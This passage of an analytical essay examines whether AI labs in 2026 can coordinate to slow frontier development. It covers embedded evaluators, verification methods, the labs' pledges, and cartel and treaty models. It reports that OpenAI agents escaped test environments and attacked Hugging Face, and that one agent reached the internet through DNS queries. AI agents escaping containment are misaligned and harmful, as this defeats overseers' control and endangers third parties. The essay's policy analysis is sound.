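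It was still slow for a race. If a lab had begun a sprint on 12 August, its rivals would have learned of it 12 weeks later, when METR published its findings on 5 November. In the hypothetical example of a secret sprint, six labs could hold back with a 12-week lag, provided that the others responded on the day of publication.

The study also depended on what Anthropic allowed. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Rivals that had agreed to spend less on capabilities would need to know that division. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. METR says it took no payment, but an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to be lenient.

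OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that OpenAI would host Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

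*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on publication. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights are valuable because rivals would learn something from a refusal.

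The four groups are there to study OpenAI's models and alignment tests, not to find out whether the company is secretly speeding up. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire examines the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. An evaluator might come across a hidden training run during this work, but a lab that wanted to conceal one could keep it outside the agreed scope.

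Staff costs should not limit how many labs evaluators can watch. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. At those rates, permanent teams at ten labs would need between 25 and 60 people. Each additional lab raises the cost but also provides more information, which larger groups need to sustain restraint. Finding skilled evaluators whom every lab trusts may be harder than paying them.

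The same evaluator can also compare several labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same four weeks. With separate reviews, one lab's figures may be months older than another's.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

Labs limit access partly because evaluators learn things that competitors could use. Software can avoid this problem by checking secret data without passing it on. In the method described in *AI Verification* (Harack 2026), both sides first inspect the checking program. The lab then runs it on its own data, and the other side sees only the result and proof that the agreed program produced it. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers what they see, the program can discard everything except the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated such a check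 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and each party kept its own data private.

A dishonest lab could try to run the program on falsified records. To prevent this, its hardware could produce a digital fingerprint of each computation as it runs. The lab would later bring its records to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where an altered record would not match its fingerprint. The other side could also keep the details of its test secret, so the lab could not prepare work that passed the test but broke the rules in other ways. Harack thinks existing secure chips are probably good enough to protect commercial models, but not secrets that a major power would try hard to steal.

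A fixed program can answer precise questions, such as whether any training run used more than a million chip-hours, but it cannot easily judge whether a lab split up a run to stay below that limit. An AI auditor might be able to. Two labs could agree on the questions and give the auditor access to their records. The auditor would request anything missing, send both labs the same short report, and then delete the data. Because the report would cover only compliance, neither lab would learn how far ahead the other was.

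Using an AI system as an auditor is still a proposal, and the system would have to be extremely reliable. Scher and Thiergart say that a trusted AI system could verify complex claims without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. The labs would also have to agree on a model. OpenAI might not trust an auditor built on Anthropic's model, Claude, and Anthropic might not trust one built by OpenAI. Using both would help less if the two models had similar blind spots.

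### What AI adds to the watching and the hiding

For now, AI mostly makes it easier for people to analyse information they already have access to. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mainly to analyse data. Similar tools could search a lab's code and training logs, or compare thousands of satellite images with power and customs records.

AI could also replace occasional reviews with continuous checks. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic and published it a week after finishing, so most of the delay came from gathering and interpreting evidence. If software did that work in a week, rivals might learn of a sprint in two weeks instead of 12.

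AI monitoring may not make interpreting the evidence much faster. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the labs had promised not to exceed 1.5 times the old pace, analysts using different methods could have disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken the promise, and checking the same scores more often would not have settled the disagreement.

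Frequent checks can also produce more false alarms. If an automated auditor wrongly reports a breach in one of every 1,000 checks, daily checks of ten labs will cause about four false alarms a year, and hourly checks about 88. People could investigate each alarm before telling the other labs, but that would take up some of the time the software saved.

A lab that wants to cheat could also use AI to generate convincing records for jobs that never ran, or to divide a forbidden training run into pieces that look like ordinary work. Scher and Thiergart count the new threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties of verification. They also expect whistleblower programmes to be effective. These programmes may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer employees would need to know about a secret project.

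### Who learns the result

Labs can retaliate against a breach only if they find out about it. In principle they can, because METR publishes its findings. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", the same rivals who would have to respond to a breach.

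Labs may not need to see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk, and if other labs trust the evaluator, a clear verdict is enough for them to retaliate. An uncertain verdict is less useful. A lab told only that a rival is probably moving twice as fast, but possibly 1.3 or three times as fast, cannot examine the data to decide whether to resume racing.

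Any lab can also read what its rivals tell investors in company filings. Cotra reports that before METR published its study, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

If a lab's breach is reported confidentially to a government, officials might be able to fine the lab or stop its training run, but rivals who never hear about the breach cannot respond to it. Each lab's restraint would then depend on whether it expected the government to act. If the government also wanted the labs to restrain one another, it would have to tell all of them promptly whether each had complied. Governments need similar information about one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rival countries doing the same.

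## Have AI labs restrained themselves together?

In the second half of 2026, leaders of four major AI companies endorsed slower development, and OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training runs. This restraint was tacit coordination only if each lab would have gone faster had it known that the others would never respond. No episode so far clearly meets that test.

### How labs respond to rivals' releases

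Labs change their release plans in response to one another. Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between it and public models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

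Anthropic held back alone in 2022, until its rivals' progress had removed much of the reason to. OpenAI hurried in 2025 because a competitor had done well. In both cases, a lab noticed a rival's launch and reacted to it, which tacit coordination requires. But the labs had not been restraining themselves together, so neither was retaliating for a breach.

Launches that fall close together are weaker evidence, because they would often happen even if no lab were responding to another. Suppose a lab has three rivals, and each releases a major model every two months on dates unrelated to anyone else's. The chance that at least one of them launches within a week of the lab's own release is about 54 per cent.

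### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies the safeguards its models need at each level of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

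Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

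Such clauses work a little like a promise to match a competitor's price. A lab that skips costly safeguards to launch sooner can expect others to skip them too, which would remove most of its advantage. But the clauses are weak deterrents, because the companies say only that they may act and present the clauses as exceptions rather than threats. Rivals may also need months to find out which safeguards a new model lacks.

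One careless lab is also enough to give all the others an excuse. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of making such a release in a given year, a lab with two rivals has a 19 per cent chance of having an excuse. With nine rivals, the chance is 61 per cent.

### The promises of 2026

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a further condition, that the labs would have to be "in multiple countries". These terms did not require any lab to slow down first. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa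 told Scientific American that he did not believe the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter did not commit any company to anything.

OpenAI paused some of its training at about the same time, for a separate reason. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and later that month paused the training for two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

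OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards during development as well as at release. According to 杨's Chinese report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Altman said that no single event had decided the matter. Neither of OpenAI's stated reasons concerned what rivals were doing.

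The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. According to another Chinese report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August, but Altman expected to release new models soon. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September. That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, though those labs might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

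In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He urged every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, hosting embedded evaluators. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need coordination across the industry and some help from government. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

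Three rivals supported him the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed the lab xAI, agreed within an hour. Altman followed an hour and a half later. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. The messages Berkowitz quotes contain no limit on speed and no date.

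On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed test environment by sending queries to a public chatbot through the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its most advanced models. It planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further against attack. ChatGPT's users were unaffected, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper.

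Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

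The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies met a government task force. They then agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable when each company chooses its own auditor.

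On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly labs could use AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two voluntary steps Anthropic took in the same direction. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

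| Step | Who could check it | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody, as no company made a promise | Nothing |
| Anthropic's promise to host evaluators, September | The evaluators and readers of their reports | Public criticism |
| Support from Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September | Nobody, without a definition of "slow" | Embarrassment at most |
| OpenAI's training pauses, July and September | Mainly OpenAI itself | Nothing fixed in advance |
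| White House accord, September | Auditors and board committees at each company | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | Embedded evaluators, if they can see the training records | Nothing fixed in advance |

None of these promises set out what the other labs would do if one of them broke it.

### Did the labs slow down?

The September promises had little visible effect on the labs' commercial plans. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. No lab had promised to limit its spending on compute, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. METR's autumn assessment still put Anthropic's rate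 of improvement at about twice that of a year earlier.

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that meant to hold back for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on public statements, would have held back alone for three weeks.

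Even when a lab announces a pause promptly, rivals cannot easily tell why it has paused. 刘 reports that some commentators wondered whether labs might start to use safety as an excuse when training runs were going badly. Others asked what evidence would let outsiders verify that OpenAI had met its own conditions for resuming. A rival might mistake a failed run for restraint and slow down in return.

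Anthropic's delay seems to be the biggest sacrifice so far. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab with a three-month lead, that delay could use up nearly half of it. But the delay applies only to pretraining, so it may not have slowed the company's other research.

The 14-day wait is much less demanding than the law Amodei wants, which would make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters comparison cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a lab finished a model that advanced the frontier every four months, a 14-day rule would keep its newest model out of capability research for about 11 per cent of the time. A 60-to-90-day rule would do so for between half and three-quarters of the time. Under either rule, the lab could still use its previous model for that research.

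The labs have matched one another most clearly on embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised on 12 September and OpenAI adopted in a narrower form in November. This looks like a leader and a follower, as in Perth's petrol market, but hosting evaluators does not slow a lab down much, and between those dates the companies signed an accord that called for outside evaluation.

### Accidents, politics and self-interest

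The incidents explain most of the pauses. OpenAI stopped training after each of its two escapes, and its conditions for resuming were about its own security. Anthropic found three escapes of its own when it reviewed past tests in July and August. It responded by moving about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training, according to 北京商报. The two companies had the same kind of accident at about the same time, so both might well have slowed down even if neither could see what the other was doing.

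The delay that Anthropic announced in November was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to it. Anthropic could have wanted the delay whatever its rivals did, because a company has good reason to protect its most valuable property. But Amodei also presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in law.

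The six signatories had already put several of the accord's practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Promising to continue them required no new restraint and no threat from rivals.

OpenAI may have had another reason to welcome a slower pace. In September, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity for Astra. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a training run if it can use the chips to serve customers. But OpenAI did not give this as a reason for its pauses, and it had a serious security problem to fix.

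Political pressure could explain the timing of the public promises. The four leaders made them about seven weeks before the midterm elections, as members of Congress were calling for action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was trying to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The accord came from the White House, and the companies set their first deadlines only after meeting its task force.

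Fear of a new law can restrain a lab without any threat of retaliation from its rivals. It can still link the labs' interests, because a crackdown provoked by one careless company would probably affect all of them, like a collective punishment carried out by the government. The companies can weaken the threat of a crackdown by promising to behave, even if they change little.

Those who suspect this regard the promises as cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their call was either a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, or an election-season stunt. The messages of support on 12 September required very little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of any intention to slow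 down.

Other steps did require sacrifices. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though Parekh notes that its share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to do much commercial harm.

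### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei attributes the spread of safety practices to a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and others adopt it to avoid losing staff, customers or public goodwill. This explanation does not rely on retaliation.

His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also argues that published safety techniques spread because other companies can copy them, and that a leading company has more influence than one that is behind.

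If this is right, labs could become more careful together without monitoring each other for breaches. Having more labs might even help, since candidates who care about safety would have more employers to choose from. The mechanism should work best for practices that candidates can see and whose drawbacks for the lab are small compared with the value of the people they attract. Hosting evaluators is probably one such practice. Slowing research sets a lab back much more, and it might drive away candidates who want to work on the most capable models.

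Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience, which is informative but hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may mention a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice mattered.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. He also points out that a company can promote good practices from second place. Amodei accepts that this still works to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. They disagree about how much Anthropic's example improves safety and how much it speeds up the field, and the events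 of 2026 do not settle either question. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, but it also released Astra the week before Anthropic called for a slower pace.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. He argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. The second criticism fits Anthropic's voluntary commitments, because the company can shorten or drop its 14-day wait. The later six-week delay is harder to describe as a benefit to Anthropic alone.

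Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects companies to capture any monitors who lack that backing. He predicts that evaluators paid a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn would end up applying for jobs there. METR's refusal to take payment from Anthropic deals with part of this problem, but its evaluators could still hope to work for the company.

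### Signalling without a threat

Amodei's essays and the replies to them are public signals. From a signal, rivals can learn what a lab is willing to do and what standard they might share. The 14-day wait is a more useful signal than a general call to slow down, because another lab could copy it exactly. But such signals do not show that any lab keeps to a standard because it fears retaliation.

Altman's remark to his staff comes closest to this kind of reasoning, because he was considering a pause that other labs would join. But he had in mind a coordinated pause, which would be an open arrangement between companies. Siddiqui does not report what OpenAI would do if a rival refused or dropped out.

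Nobody seems to have retaliated against a lab for going too fast in 2026, but this proves little either way. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so successful coordination can look the same as no coordination. Better evidence would be a lab holding back without an accident to deal with or officials to satisfy.

Anthropic's delay, which Parekh dates from November to January, offers a chance to look for joint restraint. If another lab postponed a training run that was ready to start, gave no security reason, and began it soon after Anthropic resumed, that would suggest the two were watching each other. If it also became clear that either would have started at once had the other done so, that would be the beginning of tacit coordination, though only between two labs.

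## What if some actors stay outside?

Even if Anthropic and one rival began to hold back together, the other labs could continue at full speed. They would break no promise, and they would gain ground while the two held back. Each of these labs would be an outsider, an actor that competes with the coordinating group but does not share its restraint.

Monitoring helps catch members that secretly defect, but an outsider has no defection to hide. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, distinguishes breaking a treaty after joining it from never joining. Observers have counted more than 300 breaches a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and better monitoring might deter some of them. The United States, by contrast, withdrew openly from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001.

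### Why a cartel can stop growing at three

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and set the price. The rest sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel's members have to sell less to keep the price up, so an outsider always earns more than a member. Members still earn more than they would without a cartel, and their profit rises as the cartel grows.

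A member that thinks of leaving has to consider that the price will fall once it does. A cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- no member would earn more by leaving, given the lower price that would follow
- no outsider would earn more by joining, given the higher price that would follow

The table applies profit formulas from *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986) to ten firms whose costs rise with output. The figures are scaled so that each firm earns €1,000 without a cartel.

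| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | €1,000 |
| 2 | €1,010 | €1,020 |
| 3 | €1,023 | €1,047 |
| 4 | €1,042 | €1,085 |
| 9 | €1,254 | €1,572 |
| 10 | €1,333 | – |

When two firms have formed a cartel, a third joins because doing so raises its profit from €1,020 to €1,023. A fourth firm's profit would fall from €1,047 to €1,042 if it joined, so it stays out. None of the three wants to leave, because leaving would cut its profit from €1,023 to €1,020. In a full cartel, each of the ten firms would earn €1,333, but any one of them could then earn €1,572 by leaving.

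With these costs and this demand, three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms. The three firms gain very little, and almost nothing in a large industry, where they barely affect the price. When Selten asked why the number should be three, d'Aspremont answered that other markets could give other numbers. Posada finds that free-riding need not arise when the firms' products differ.

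More generally, d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. If firms join one at a time for as long as joining is profitable, the cartel stops growing when the next firm would rather stay out or no firms are left. Because the last firm to join gained by joining, no member would gain by leaving.

### Treaties that everyone keeps

In the early 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties. A study published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through his model with ten identical countries. Each country pays for its own clean-up, but all ten benefit. A country acting alone cleans up 40 units. Treaty members choose the amount that is best for them as a group, which for each member is 40 units times the number of members. In a treaty of three, each member therefore cleans up 120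 units.

| Treaty members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A third country gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and the model assumes it joins. A fourth would lose 600 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of what the ten countries could gain together. Every member already does what it agreed to do, so better monitoring would not add any countries.

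This result assumes that the countries are identical, that there is only one treaty, and that nobody pays an outsider to join. It also assumes that when a member leaves, the others respond only by recalculating how much clean-up suits them. With other costs and benefits, the stable treaty can have anywhere from no members to every country. But in the model, large treaties are stable only where countries gain little by cooperating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concludes that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 are a small number for others.

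An obvious reply from the theory of repeated games is that members could threaten firms that leave, as Joseph Stiglitz suggested when d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz presented their paper. In the ten-country example, suppose that all cooperation ends for good as soon as one country stops contributing. A discount factor of 0.5 is then enough to keep every country in, and would be enough for any number of countries.

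But the others would not want to carry out this threat. If one country left, the remaining nine could get 16,600 each by continuing without it and only 3,800 each by giving up, so the leaver can foresee that they will continue. The threat of a permanent price war among petrol stations is doubtful for the same reason, since all the owners would soon want to call it off. FAO therefore also considers the case where countries can use only punishments that the others would not want to cancel. In one set of calculations under this restriction, the largest group that can cooperate fully falls from 102 countries to 67 as the possible gains more than double.

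Real treaties only partly fit this pattern. According to Finus, 186 countries joined the climate convention, which set no specific limits on emissions, but only 38 originally accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer grew from 26 signatories in 1987 to 181 members. It did set limits, but cheap substitutes had become available, and the few studies of its effect suggest that countries cut little more than they would have anyway.

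### How far behind are the outsiders?

There is no agreed count of frontier labs, because the number depends on how far behind a lab can be and still matter. Apart from the chipmaker Nvidia, five American companies signed the White House accord. Chinese companies trail the American leaders by some months, but they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI, without giving a figure.

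*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These figures date from November 2025, and a lab with unreleased models could be more advanced than it appears.

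If the leaders slow down instead of stopping, they have longer. The table assumes that outsiders keep moving at the leaders' old pace.

| Leaders' new pace | Time for an outsider six months behind to catch up | Time for an outsider two years behind to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 2 years |
| Half the old pace | 1 year | 4 years |
| Three-quarters of the old pace | 2 years | 8 years |

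An outsider that relied on copying the leaders, like the follower in Gan's model, would take longer. One that used AI to speed up its own research might need less time. By this estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay used up about a quarter of a six-month lead. American labs could keep their lead through one such delay if China didn't join it, but probably not through four in a row.

### When can the leaders ignore them?

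In Perth, the large petrol retailers kept coordinating although many independents stayed out. An independent station could take only some of their customers, whereas one outsider in a race might take the whole prize.

The invented example of a secret sprint shows how much this matters. In that example, p is the chance that a sprinting lab wins before the others respond, and ρ is the share of the prize's expected value that racing destroys. Now add an outsider that wins with probability x if all the members hold back, and suppose that it has no chance if any of them races. The largest number of members that can hold back becomes

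n ≤ 1 + (ρ − x)/((1 − ρ)p).

The table sets ρ at 0.2. Its two columns of results correspond to response lags of about six months and about five weeks.

| Outsider's chance of winning (x) | Slow response (p = 0.1) | Fast response (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.15 | None | 4 |
| 0.2 | None | None |

Faster monitoring within the group helps as long as the outsider's chance is small. Once that chance reaches 20 per cent, the members no longer gain by holding back, no matter how quickly they could catch one another.

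The outsider may also cause the disaster the members are trying to avoid. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes the 2025 proposal's main authors, argues that a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's caution. If disaster is likely whatever the members do, they gain less by holding back, and ρ falls too.

Leaders can ignore an outsider if their pause is much shorter than the time it needs to catch up, or if it is too poorly equipped to catch up at all. They can't ignore a capable rival during a pause of several years. Watching the outsider still helps somewhat, because leaders who know its progress can hold back until it comes close instead of racing in case it does. Open-weight releases reveal part of that progress.

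### Making it worthwhile to join

The treaty example also shows how large an inducement would have to be. To keep a fourth country in, each member would need a benefit worth 600 that outsiders did not get. To keep all ten in, the benefit would have to be worth 12,600, more than half of what each gets from full cooperation. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would work equally well.

Outsiders are easier to constrain in AI than in most fields, because developers need chips that few companies can make. According to the MIRI team, the companies that design the chips are mostly American, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies an essential machine. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell to outsiders, whose existing chips would slowly wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders could still look for more efficient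 algorithms, hire researchers from member countries or rent computing power abroad, so the team would restrict those activities too.

Chip controls are harder to use when the outsider is China itself. They may keep Chinese labs further behind, which would give American labs more room to slow down. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would leave it with less to gain by joining. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Whether China would accept both is uncertain.

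Members could also share benefits among themselves. The MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, helping poorer countries with the costs of joining, and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol similarly helped developing countries pay to phase out the controlled chemicals and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

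A promise can also be made conditional on enough others making it. The Montreal Protocol came into force only after eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Anthropic's June proposal for a global slowdown had the same form. Such a condition means nobody has to go first, but it does less to keep members in afterwards. If one lab left, the others might prefer to continue without it, as the nine countries would, so it could leave without ending the slowdown.

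### What the United States and China have agreed

If the US and Chinese governments could each hold their own labs to a common pace, the race would have two main decision-makers instead of perhaps ten. They have not tried this. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

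Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would share methods of testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan did not commit either country to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

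The hotline could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked an American company, a quick warning might persuade Washington that the attack was an accident. But a government would use the hotline to report what it wanted the other to know, and would be unlikely to disclose that its labs were speeding up.

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng,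 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists new American restrictions on chips among the main threats to the improved relationship.

### A draft treaty and its critics

Scher and colleagues propose going much further than a hotline, by replacing tacit coordination with a formal agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well below the frontier. Members would also gather their AI chips in monitored sites and ban some research into better algorithms.

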